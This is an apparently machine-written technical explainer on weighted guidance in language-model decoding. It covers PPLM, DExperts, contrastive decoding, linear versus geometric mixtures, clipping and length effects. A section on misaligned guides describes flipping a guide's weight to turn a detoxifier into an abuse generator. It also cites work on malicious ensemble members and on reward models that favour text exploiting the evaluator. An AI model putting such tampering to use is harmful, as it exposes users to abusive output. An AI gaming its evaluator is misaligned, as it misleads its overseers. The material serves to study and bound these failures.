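# Weighted guidance signals in text generation: how the weight works and how it fails

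## What a guidance weight is

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Guided text generation techniques steer the model by combining each prediction with a signal from a second source. The guidance weight is a number that sets how much this signal counts. Researchers have used guidance to keep text free of abuse, keep it to a topic or tone, and make answers follow an instruction more closely. The second source may be wrong, and a larger weight increases the effect of its errors as well as its benefits.

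### How a model picks the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary of many thousands. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities sum to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by e, about 2.7.

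The program then chooses a token. Greedy choice always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones or adjusting a "temperature" that flattens or sharpens the distribution. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that greedy choice tends towards repetition and can miss a good continuation that starts with a less likely word, while sampling from too wide a pool lets in gibberish. With either method, the program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so one bad choice can spoil what comes after it.

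### One sentence at three weights

Suppose the text so far is "The potato is a popular", and only three continuations are possible. The base model, meaning the language model under steering, gives "snack" a logit of 3, "crop" 2 and "experiment" −1. The user wants scientific prose. A second model that recognises scientific writing, the guidance model or guide, scores the same three tokens 0, 1.5 and 3. A simple form of guidance adds the two:

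guided logit = base logit + w × guide's score

Here w is the guidance weight. Papers also write it as alpha, beta, gamma, lambda or omega. With these invented numbers, softmax gives:

| Weight w | "snack" | "crop" | "experiment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 3 | under 1% | 18% | 81% |

At a weight of 0, the guide has no effect. At 1, "crop" becomes more likely than "snack", which is roughly what the user wanted. At 3, the most likely word is one that the base model gave a probability of about 1 in 76.

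Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, ran a real experiment very similar to this example. They prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with "The potato" and increased the strength of a guide built from a list of science words. Without guidance, the model called potato chips "one of the best-selling snacks in the world". At a strength of 0.03, it wrote about a research team and how the plant's cells make chemical energy. At 0.05, it wrote "Scientists experiment and", then repeated "experiment" to the end of the sample. Two other samples had already fallen into similar repetition at 0.03. These strengths look tiny beside 1 and 3 because this weight sets the size of a step through the model's internal activations instead of multiplying a logit. Weights from different papers are rarely on the same scale.

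### Measuring how far guidance has moved the model

Even within one method, w is a poor measure of how much the output has changed. A guide that scores every token alike changes nothing at any weight. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the guided and unguided distributions. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the guided probability times the natural logarithm of the guided probability over the unguided probability. For the potato sentence at w = 1, the terms for "snack", "crop" and "experiment" are about −0.258, 0.395 and 0.271, a total of 0.41 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The divergence is zero at w = 0 and 3.25 at w = 3, about eight times its value at w = 1. Swapping the two distributions changes the result, to 0.34 at w = 1.

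In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalise KL divergence rather than the size of the intervention, because two interventions of equal size can change the probabilities by very different amounts. They also state that the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, along text that the steered model writes. At 0.41 nats per token, a 100-token response has a divergence of 41 nats.

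### Why steer during generation

Instead of using a guide, one could retrain the model or word the prompt better. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation and must be repeated for each new requirement, whereas a guide can take very little. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered a model with two small language models, one trained on wanted text and the other on unwanted text. Three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments, using one graphics processor, was enough to cut toxicity substantially, although more data helped further.

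Prompts are easy to change but give coarse control. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on setting numerically how closely a model follows an instruction, gives the example of a user who asks for a short answer, gets one that is far too short, and must rephrase and try again. A weight can change with each request. A parent could set it high for a child-safety instruction, and a company could set its own level for a product policy. Liu and colleagues similarly contrasted aggressively positive marketing copy with a chatbot that need only be friendly.

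A small guide can also steer a much larger model, sometimes without access to its parameters. Liu and colleagues applied theirs to a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. The share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. The two models normally have to share a vocabulary because their predictions are combined token by token, and running the guide takes computing time.

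### From PPLM to contrastive decoding

In 2017 and 2018, researchers reweighted candidate words with keyword lists and small classifiers, which often made the text less fluent. The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), introduced by Dathathri and colleagues in 2019, changes the base model's activations instead. Its guide is a word list or a single trained layer. Before picking each token, the program calculates which change to the activations would raise the guide's score and takes three to ten small steps in that direction. Human judges rated 46.9% of the steered passages as on topic, compared with 11.1% of the unsteered ones.

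*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports that PPLM takes 3.1 seconds per token on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, compared with 0.06 seconds unguided. GeDi's guide is a 345-million-parameter language model with two modes, one for wanted text and one for unwanted text. The method applies Bayes' rule to the two modes' predictions to compute the probability that each possible next token belongs to the wanted class, for the whole vocabulary at once. It then multiplies the base model's probability for each token by this probability raised to the power w. Generation takes 0.095 seconds per token.

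DExperts (2021) dropped the classification step. It subtracts the logits of an "anti-expert" from those of an "expert", multiplies the difference by w, and adds the result to the base model's logits. With w = 2 and GPT-2 as the base, this reduced the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation from 52% to about 13%, but it also raised perplexity from 25 to 32. Perplexity is a score that goes up as text becomes less probable under another language model.

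*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used no specially trained guide and favoured tokens to which a large model gives a higher probability than a small one does. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) returned to the expert and anti-expert formula, with a small tuned model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert, instead of tuning a large model directly.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

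Guidance is far more common in research than in products. Wang and colleagues' survey lists contrastive and guided decoding among three main paradigms, with applications to factual errors, safety, reasoning and image description. Outside text generation, the most widely used technique is classifier-free guidance, in which the guide is the same model run on a different input. It is standard in image generators. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026) write in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* that it is "not widely adopted" in serving language models and does not reliably improve models that handle both images and text. They mention this in passing and give no count of deployments. One likely reason for the limited adoption is that every token takes two passes through the model.

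Some newer work uses guidance during training instead of serving. *DIAL* trains a small adapter to imitate guided predictions at weights from 0.5 to 2, where 1 is the ordinary prompted model. Above 2, the guided text loses coherence. With the adapter, the base model runs at 96–99% of its normal speed. Li and colleagues compare a model's predictions under the normal prompt with those under a prompt that asks for a wrong answer, and use the KL divergence between them to decide which tokens should count most in reinforcement learning. *OGLS-SD* (2026) builds its training signal from a weighted difference between logits based on verified correct attempts and logits based on verified incorrect ones.

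Recent papers also study guidance at generation time. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) replaces the guide with a table of token statistics. Two others study diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of from left to right. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) covers classifier-free guidance in these models, and *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) covers guidance by a reward model. The weight w still needs careful tuning. In *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), a wide range of weights improved multiple-choice scoring, with the best near 0.5, but free generation could handle only 0.2 to 0.3 because early changes compound as the text grows.

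### Four ways a guide can be misaligned

A guide is misaligned when its signal points away from what the user wants. In the simplest case, the guide is wrong at the positions where the base model needs help. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) examined a method that lets a guide choose the next token whenever the base model is unsure. Across nine models and six benchmarks, some pairings of base model and guide improved and others failed badly. Pairings in which the guide supplied more than about a fifth of the tokens tended to do worse. The paper's explanation is that positions that are hard for the base model are often hard for the guide too. If the guide proposes a plus sign where the sum needs a minus, the base model has to continue from the error, which makes it unsure again and brings in more guidance. The evidence for this is mostly correlational, but the mechanism is plausible.

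Liu and colleagues cite research showing that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities and of text by writers from racial minorities. If such a classifier served as the guide, raising the weight w would push the model away from harmless sentences about those groups. The errors would all run in the same direction, so they would not average out over a long text.

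A guide trained on the wrong target can accurately measure something other than what was intended. When Krause and colleagues fine-tuned a model on film reviews to control sentiment and generated text with it directly, it tended to turn any prompt into a film review. The model worked much better as a guide, because positive and negative reviews are both about films and comparing them cancels what they share. Reward models, which score the quality of an answer, have a subtler version of this problem. Entesari and colleagues warn that an imperfect reward model may give higher scores to text that exploits the evaluator than to text that is actually better, which is how over-optimization starts.

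Lastly, someone may have tampered with the guide. With an expert and an anti-expert, this takes almost no skill, because swapping the two models or flipping the sign of w turns a detoxifier into a generator of abuse. In a harmless rewriting test by Liu and colleagues, w = −3.5 changed a sentence praising oat milk into "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment." Liu and colleagues acknowledge that detoxification methods can also be used to produce toxic text, as do Dathathri and colleagues. A tampered guide may still make predictions with high confidence, so a safeguard that relies on the guide's confidence may not catch it.

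### The trade-off in choosing w

*Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of guidance on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, but the reweighting has the same form. Guidance favours courses of action that can still succeed over those that cannot by some gap, measured in logarithms. The log-odds of staying on a workable course equal the log-odds without guidance plus this gap. Guidance therefore helps when the gap is positive and harms when it is negative, and increasing its strength enlarges the effect.

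If a base model is right half the time, a good guide with a gap of +2 raises its accuracy to 88%, and a bad guide with a gap of −2 lowers it to 12%. A smaller weight that shrinks both gaps to a quarter changes those figures to 62% and 38%. Each guide then shifts accuracy by 12 percentage points instead of 38, so a weight low enough to limit the harm from a bad guide may also lose much of the benefit of a good one.

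Changing w alone can turn a useful guide into a harmful one if the guide is only partly right. In the potato example, "crop" rises from 27% to 55% as w increases, then falls to 18% because the guide scores a worse word even higher. The paper also claims that strength changes the size of the gap and never its sign, which is too simple for such a guide.

Limiting how often the guide intervenes does not avoid the problem either. Gan and colleagues tried rejecting all further suggestions once the guide had intervened on 15% of tokens. Results on the difficult pairings got worse because the limit rejected good suggestions along with bad ones.

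## Averaging or multiplying predictions: how much harm a bad guide can do

The harm a misaligned guide can do depends on w and on the rule that combines its predictions with the base model's. Statisticians studied such rules long before language models existed, because they needed to merge several experts' probabilities for the same event. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews this field. The two main rules in opinion pooling, as the field is known, are to average the probabilities or to multiply them, and most guidance methods use one or the other.

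### The same hostile guide under both rules

Suppose the text so far is "Take these tablets with a glass of", and only three words can follow. The base model gives "water" a probability of 0.60, "milk" 0.35 and "whisky" 0.05. A hostile guide gives them 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. These numbers are invented. Writing p for the base model's probability of a token and q for the guide's, the two rules are:

linear mixture: guided probability = (1 − w) × p + w × q

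geometric mixture: guided probability is proportional to p^(1 − w) × q^w

At w = 0.2, the linear mixture gives "water" a probability of 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.48. The geometric mixture gives "water" a score of 0.60^0.8 × 0.01^0.2, or about 0.265. The same formula gives "milk" 0.172 and "whisky" 0.091. These scores add up to 0.527, so the program divides each by 0.527 to get probabilities.

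| Weight w | Linear (water, milk, whisky) | Geometric (water, milk, whisky) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 0.56, 0.34, 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.48, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.31, 0.18, 0.52 | 0.22, 0.17, 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.13, 0.08, 0.79 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.93 |

Below a weight of about 0.36, "whisky" is more likely under the linear mixture. Above it, "whisky" is more likely under the geometric one.

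Sampling from a linear mixture means picking the guide with probability w, or the base model otherwise, and then drawing a token from the chosen model. *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012) describes linear pooling this way. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains multiplication similarly: the product of the models' probabilities for a token is the chance that all of them, drawing independently, draw that token. At low weights, multiplication gives "whisky" a low probability because the base model would rarely draw it.

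Each rule is also the best compromise between the two original distributions under one direction of KL divergence. Heskes (1997), in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, derives the geometric mixture as the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences from itself to the two originals. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that the linear mixture minimises the weighted sum of divergences from the two originals to itself. In practice, the product avoids tokens that either model gives a very low probability, while the average keeps every token that either model gives a high probability.

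### Adding a signal to the logits

Most of the methods in the previous section add something to the base model's logits, which is multiplication in another notation. Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, a logit is the logarithm of a probability. Averaging two models' logits therefore gives a geometric mixture of their probabilities, not a linear one, as Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, points out. The weighted average can also be rearranged:

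(1 − w) × log p + w × log q = log p + w × (log q − log p)

The right-hand side has the additive form, base logit plus w times a signal. The signal here is how much higher the guide scores the token than the base model does. Other methods use a different signal, such as a reward score or the difference between two small models. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) works through the case of two small models, where adding w times the difference between their logits multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small models' probabilities, raised to the power w.

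The meaning of w depends on the signal. If the signal is log q alone, the guided probability is proportional to p × q^w, and the base model keeps its full influence at every weight. The hostile guide then raises the probability of "whisky" to 34% at w = 0.5, compared with 62% in the geometric mixture.

The geometric mixture and p × q^w also differ when the guide agrees exactly with the base model. The mixture leaves the prediction unchanged, but p × q^w sharpens it. At w = 1, it turns probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 into 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01. Allard and colleagues argue that this can be right, because two separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion should count for more than one. The argument is weaker if the guide shares most of its training data with the base model, because sharpening then counts the same evidence twice.

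### Weights above 1 and below 0

With a weight between 0 and 1, both mixtures lie between the base model and the guide. A weight above 1 extrapolates, continuing past the guide in the same direction. A negative weight inverts the guide and moves the prediction away from it.

Linear mixtures can hardly use weights above 1 or below 0. At w = 1.5, the tablet example gives "water" a probability of −0.285 and "whisky" 1.445, neither of which is a valid probability. With these two models, the formula gives valid probabilities only when w is between about −0.05 and 1.02. Allard and colleagues note that statisticians have studied linear mixtures with negative weights, but that keeping every weight between 0 and 1 is the safe choice.

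Geometric mixtures stay valid at any weight, provided that no probability is exactly zero. For example, if a mildly helpful guide gives "water" 0.70, "milk" 0.28 and "whisky" 0.02, the mixture at w = 2 gives them 0.78, 0.21 and under 0.01, so "whisky" is even less likely than under the guide alone. Extrapolation is attractive because it produces a strong effect from a weak guide, but it also exaggerates the guide's mistakes.

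With the hostile guide, w = −0.5 improves on no guidance, because "whisky" drops from 5% to 0.2%. The same weight with the helpful guide raises "whisky" to 8%. In a large vocabulary, inversion also has the side effect of greatly boosting any token the guide gives almost no probability, because it divides by a power of that probability. For example, if the base model gives a nonsense token one chance in a million and the hostile guide gives it one in 10^15, w = −0.5 raises its probability to about 0.5%.

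In the general additive form, only the sign of w has a fixed meaning. Doubling the signal and halving w gives the same result, so w = 1 is not a boundary.

Heskes kept the weights nonnegative and made them sum to 1 to make them easier to interpret and to prevent overfitting when they are estimated from data. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, drop both restrictions, so a weight can sharpen a reliable model or invert a misleading one.

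Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, tested averaging and extrapolation with a malicious member. They combined five fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then added a sixth that they had trained to give wrong or unsafe answers. When they averaged the logits of all the models, adding the sixth raised the mean score over ten benchmarks from 0.487 to 0.500, whether they had trained it with bad examples or with an inverted reward. They attribute the lack of harm to each model's small coefficient, here one sixth.

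Their other method added a multiple of the difference between the best and worst models' logits to the best model's logits, which extrapolates from the worst model past the best. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 0.565 to 0.371 with one malicious model and to 0.220 with the other. This was probably because the malicious model became the worst member, so the formula subtracted its logits, and moving away from a deliberately wrong answer does not lead to the right one. On a safety benchmark, however, the score rose from 0.440 to 0.633 and 0.699.

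The averaging result is encouraging, but the small weight does not fully explain it. At a weight of one sixth, the hostile guide in the tablet example still raises the chance of "whisky" from 5% to 14%. The malicious models also came from the same Qwen model as the others, and nobody had trained them to exploit the averaging rule. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated attackers might behave differently.

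### The limit on a linear mixture

For a linear mixture, a cap on the harm follows directly from the formula. Subtracting p from both sides gives

guided probability − p = w × (q − p)

Since q and p are probabilities, the rising tokens together cannot gain more than w. In the example at w = 0.2, the guide moves 0.186 of the probability, all of it to "whisky". The term w × q is never negative, so every token keeps at least (1 − w) times its base probability. "Water" cannot fall below 0.48 at this weight, whatever the guide predicts.

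The same arithmetic applies to groups of tokens. If the base model gives harmful continuations a total probability of 5%, then at w = 0.2 the guide can raise that total to at most 0.8 × 5% + 20%, or 24%. This limit holds whether the guide makes an honest error or an attacker controls it completely.

The linear mixture does not protect against tokens that the base model would practically never choose. Suppose the base model gives "whisky" one chance in a billion instead of one in twenty, with the difference going to "milk". At w = 0.2, the linear mixture still gives "whisky" 19.6%, while the geometric mixture gives it about one chance in seven million. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction* raises the related concern that averaging can produce a token with a high probability under one model and a low probability under the others, and the models then have to continue from unfamiliar text.

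Averaging limits how much a guide can help as well as how much it can harm. Chan and colleagues show this for mixtures of whole texts, where a single random draw decides which model writes the entire answer. The expected accuracy is then the weighted average of the two models' accuracies, so no weight between 0 and 1 can beat the better model. If the base model is right 80% of the time and the guide has weight w = 0.2, the expected accuracy is 64% with a guide that is always wrong and 84% with one that is always right.

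Multiplying predictions can work better than averaging them, because two models that make different mistakes may agree mainly on right answers. Chan and colleagues combined pairs of prompts or pairs of models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as writing database queries and solving mathematics problems. Combinations that favour agreement, including the product, generally did better than averaging. They often beat the best single member too, although not on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. In the geological simulations of Allard and colleagues, multiplication also gave the best predictions and averaging the worst. All the members of these combinations were meant to give correct predictions, so the results don't show how much harm a hostile guide could do.

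### How a product lets the guide veto a token

If the guide gives a token zero probability, a geometric mixture also gives it zero at any positive guide weight, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. Heskes calls this a drawback of the method, but only where the individual probabilities are "not carefully estimated". Careful estimation is a reasonable assumption for a committee of experts all doing their best, but it gives no protection against a guide that someone has tampered with.

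A hostile guide can dominate the geometric mixture without setting any probability to exactly zero. Suppose it gives "water" and "milk" one chance in 10^30 each and "whisky" nearly everything. At w = 0.1, "whisky" gets 98.5% in the geometric mixture and 14.5% in the linear one. Anyone who controls the guide's output can produce these probabilities by setting the logits for "water" and "milk" only 69 lower than the logit for "whisky". No positive weight is therefore safe in the geometric mixture unless the signal is limited.

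Heskes proves that the KL divergence from the true distribution to the geometric mixture is never larger than the weighted average of the divergences from the true distribution to each member. The same bound holds for the linear mixture. If the base model in the tablet example is exactly right, its own divergence is zero and the hostile guide's is 3.55 nats. At w = 0.2, the bound is therefore 0.71 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.07. But if a guide gives a correct token zero probability, its divergence is infinite and this bound sets no limit. For the linear mixture, the (1 − w) floor separately limits the divergence to −log(1 − w), or 0.22 nats at this weight, for any guide.

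Under multiplication, the base model can also rule out a word at any weight below 1, which is why the one-in-a-billion "whisky" stayed so rare. A hostile guide can't easily introduce a word that the base model would never use, but it can remove every acceptable one. Under averaging, it can introduce such a word, but only with probability at most w.

For pooling in geology, Allard and colleagues suggest keeping every probability between 0.001 and 0.999. At w = 0.2, the guide could then change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most about 16. This limit can't be used with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, because a minimum of 0.001 for each would add up to 100, and the probabilities must add up to 1. A minimum of one in ten million would fit, but at the same weight it would let the guide change the odds by a factor of up to about 630.

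### Clipping the signal

Limiting the signal itself works better. In the additive form, clipping replaces any signal above B with B and any signal below −B with −B. The largest possible difference between two tokens' signals is then 2B. Multiplying by w and converting from logits to odds gives the limit:

the odds between any two tokens change by at most a factor of exp(2wB)

In the geometric mixture of the tablet example, the unclipped signals are −4.1 for "water", −3.6 for "milk" and 3.0 for "whisky". Clipping at B = 1 turns them into −1, −1 and 1. At w = 0.5, the odds of "whisky" against "water" then rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the probability of "whisky" is 12.5% instead of 62%. The guide that gave "water" one chance in 10^30 has the same effect after clipping, so it can no longer rule out "water" by itself.

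Clipping is most developed in privacy research, where the aim is to let a model imitate confidential documents without letting any one document influence the output too much. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024) runs the model once per document, clips each set of logits and averages them. In any use of clipping, adding a constant to all logits changes which values exceed the limit, even though it doesn't change the probabilities. With a limit of 10, for example, logits of 100, 101 and 102 would all become 10, and the model's preferences would be lost. The paper's method therefore shifts the logits before clipping so that the largest one equals the upper limit.

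*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) clips only the difference between the logits computed with a document and those computed without it. On medical records, these differences were about a tenth as spread out as the logits. A clipping limit of about 1 left more than 95% of the differences unchanged, while the full logits needed a limit of about 8 for the same result.

If the limit is too small, clipping the full logits makes all tokens nearly equally likely and produces gibberish, whereas clipping the difference removes the guide's influence and leaves the base model's ordinary text.

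A clipped signal can still carry useful information. On the medical records, Vinod and colleagues used MAUVE, which scores how closely generated text resembles real text. Their base model scored 68.6% without documents and about 71–74% with clipped signals from them, using 8 to 16 runs of the model per token. The earlier method needed 64 to 128 runs to reach 70–72%. However, clipping limits strong signals whether they are good or bad, so a guide that correctly pushed hard against "whisky" would hit the same limit as the hostile guide.

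### Greedy choice and near-ties

All the limits so far apply to probabilities. If the program samples, they also apply to how often each token appears, since a token with a 2% higher probability appears 2% more often. But under greedy choice, where the program always picks the most probable token, a tiny change in probability can change which token it picks.

In a linear mixture, if the base model's most probable token leads the second by g, no guide can change the greedy choice while w is below g / (1 + g). "Water" leads "milk" by 0.25, so the threshold is 0.2. At that weight, a guide that puts all its probability on "milk" gives both words a probability of 0.48. The hostile guide in the table needs a weight of 0.36 because "whisky" is further behind "water" in the base model's prediction.

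If the base model is nearly tied, with 0.476 for "water" and 0.474 for "milk", a guide needs a weight of only about 0.002 to decide the word. With a clipped signal, the guide can't change the greedy choice as long as 2wB is less than the logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities. For this near-tie and B = 1, that limit is also a weight of about 0.002. An unclipped product has no safe weight, even when the base model is confident, because the guide can veto the base model's choice.

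Existing methods combine a linear mixture with greedy choice. BlendIn, by Gan and colleagues, takes the most probable token from the average of the two predictions. In such a method, the guide still provably moves at most w of the probability, but this bound does not limit how many words the guide changes.

### From one token to a whole text

A limit that looks strict for one token can be loose for a long answer. Suppose a linear mixture with w = 0.01 generates a text of 500 tokens. Each token has a 1% chance of being sampled from the guide instead of the base model, so the chance that none come from the guide is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The chance that the guided text differs somewhere from what the base model would have written is therefore at most 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

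This limit is the worst case, because a token drawn from the guide may be the same one the base model would have produced. If the two predictions place only 10% of the probability differently on average, a guide with a weight of 0.01 shifts about 0.1% of the probability per token, and the chance that at least one of 500 tokens differs is about 39%. But a safety guarantee has to cover the worst case. Keeping the limit below 5% for 500 tokens would take a weight of about 0.0001, at which a good guide would have almost no effect.

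The random choice between the two models can instead be made once for the whole text. At w = 0.01, the base model then writes the entire answer 99% of the time, so the limit is 1% at any length. But in the other 1% of cases, the guide writes the entire answer with no correction from the base model.

The limits for clipped signals also grow with the length of the text. Clipping at B lets a single token's probability change by a factor of up to exp(2wB), and over T tokens these factors multiply to exp(2wBT). With w = 0.01, B = 1 and 500 tokens, that is e^10, or about 22,000, so a text that the base model would write one time in a million could come up one time in 45. Privacy methods must account for the same growth. The guarantee in *InvisibleInk* weakens in proportion to the length of the text, and keeping it constant requires halving the clipping limit for a text four times as long. In its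 simplest accounting, *Private PoEtry* (2026) divides a fixed privacy budget equally among the tokens, so each token's share shrinks as the text gets longer.

Multiplying two models' predictions token by token does not give the product of their probabilities for whole texts. Chan and colleagues showed this using GPT-2 with two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The product should favour people who are both a physicist and an author. They generated 200 completions and scored each one in both ways. Multiplying whole-text probabilities favoured "Carl Sagan.", whereas multiplying token by token gave too much weight to "a great guy." The word "a" is a plausible start under both prompts, so the token-by-token method favours it before it becomes clear that the sentence will name nobody.

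Chan and colleagues then compared the scores with GPT-2's own probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for whole-text products and 0.090 for token-by-token products. Computing the whole-text product exactly is infeasible because there are infinitely many possible texts. They approximate it by extending several partial texts in parallel and repeatedly replacing less promising ones with copies of better ones, which takes more computation.

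Small imbalances can also grow from one step to the next. Backour studied a system that averages the logits of two continuations, then resets the weight according to how strongly the result favours each. Backour's analysis predicts that when the two continuations lead to sufficiently different preferences, whichever starts slightly ahead takes over almost completely. In 50-step runs with a Qwen and a Gemma model, mixtures that began just above and just below one half moved quickly to opposite extremes. This feedback loop cannot occur in ordinary guidance, which keeps w fixed, but a method that recomputes the weight from its own output could create one.

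## Contrastive decoding and classifier-free guidance

Contrastive decoding and classifier-free guidance give the guide a negative weight because it predicts worse than the base model. The guide is a weaker model in contrastive decoding, and the base model itself, run without the prompt, in classifier-free guidance. Both methods assume that moving away from the worse prediction also moves away from its mistakes.

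### Subtracting a weaker model's score

Large and small language models make similar mistakes, most clearly repetition, but small ones make them more often. Li and colleagues, who introduced contrastive decoding in 2022, found that under greedy decoding 71% of the four-token sequences from GPT-2 XL were repeats, compared with 40% from the much larger GPT-3. They reasoned that a token much likelier under a small model than a large one is probably such a mistake, while a token much likelier under the large model probably reflects something the small one has not learned.

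Their method chooses each token as follows:

1. A strong model and a weak model each compute a probability for every possible next token.
2. The program discards all tokens with less than a tenth of the probability that the strong model gives its top token. This step is the plausibility constraint.
3. For each remaining token, the program subtracts the weak model's log probability from the strong model's.
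4. Tokens with a large difference win. The program keeps the five best partial texts at each step instead of only one.

In one example, a biography has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii. The strong model gives much of its probability to repeating those names and only 10% to "1961", the year of birth. The weak model gives "1961" a far lower probability, so subtracting the weak model's scores from the strong model's ranks "1961" first.

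On Wikipedia text, Li and colleagues compared the average score per token for repetitive text, human writing and randomly sampled text. Under the strong model's log probability alone, repetitive text scored highest, at −0.79, compared with −2.93 for sampled text and −3.20 for human writing. Subtracting the weak model's log probability put human writing first at 0.62, just ahead of sampled text at 0.59, and repetitive text last at 0.21. The difference between the two models is therefore good at detecting repetition but barely separates human writing from sampled text.

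For coherence, human judges preferred the method 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, which draws from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. For fluency, they preferred it 1.4 times as often. In summarisation, using a small summarising model as the guide gave worse results than using no guide, probably because small models already do this task well, so the subtraction penalises good choices.

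### The plausibility constraint

Without step 2, the subtraction fails in two ways. One is the false positive, an absurd token with a high score. In the Honolulu example, the strong model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, and the weak model gave it about 8 in 100 trillion. Both probabilities are negligible, but the strong model's is tens of thousands of times larger. The token's score is the logarithm of that ratio, 10.6, which is higher than the score of "1961" or "Hawaii".

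A false negative is an obviously correct token with a low score. For example, the models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of nearly 0.99, so its score, the difference in log probability, is only 0.0006. Many bad continuations score higher.

The constraint prevents both failures. "NetMessage" is far below the cut-off, so it is excluded. After "unic", only "orn" is above the cut-off, so it is chosen whatever its score. With a cut-off of one tenth, the guide has no influence once the strong model gives its top token a probability above 1/1.1, or about 91%, because no other token can then reach a tenth of that.

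When Li and colleagues removed the constraint, the MAUVE resemblance score fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and perplexity rose from about 18 to 200,000.

The constraint also protects against a misaligned guide by limiting which tokens guidance can choose, but it doesn't limit how guidance ranks the tokens that remain. In the tablet example, the base model's top token has a probability of 0.60, so the cut-off is 0.06. "Whisky", at 0.05, cannot appear at any weight, whatever the guide predicts. If the base model had given "whisky" 0.07, a misaligned guide with a large weight could have made it almost certain.

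### A weight for the contrast

In the original method, the strong model's own preferences count only through the constraint. Among the remaining tokens, the program looks at nothing but the difference. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a gentler version with an adjustable weight, which they call beta:

guided logit = (1 + w) × strong logit − w × weak logit

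This equals the strong logit plus w times the difference between the two logits. As w grows, the ranking approaches that of the original method, which in effect has an infinite weight and therefore depends heavily on the constraint.

O'Brien and Lewis tested the weighted form on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with the LLaMA models of early 2023. The weak model had 1.5 billion parameters. These are the percentages of correct answers:

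| Strong model | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| 30 billion | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| 65 billion | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

A weight of 0.5 was best for the three smaller models and nearly best for the largest. At w = 1, the largest model scored 6.4 points lower than with no guidance, while the other three kept some of their gains. Far stronger models have since replaced these, but the scores show that a helpful weight can be close to a harmful one.

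The choice of weak model mattered as much as the weight. With the 65-billion-parameter model at w = 0.5, using a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model as the weak model lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 49.9%, whereas using a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised it to 56.8%. The amount of training also mattered, since copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model from 10% and 23% of the way through training raised accuracy to 57.0% and 56.8%. Subtracting a weak model apparently helps only if that model lacks the skill the user wants to strengthen.

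The gains also depended on the task. On two tests of factual recall, the largest model lost about two points. On bare multiplication and subtraction, it fell from 58.4% to 57.6%. On common-sense questions, scores fell for the smaller models and rose slightly on average for the largest. The method also did not consistently improve GSM8K scores without written-out reasoning steps. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the method strengthens what the large model has learned and the small one has not, which cannot help when a problem is too hard for both. This fits the results on MATH, a harder set of problems, where the largest model fell from 10.6% to 10.3%.

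O'Brien and Lewis estimate that this small extra model increased computation by about 3%, including the effect of slightly longer answers.

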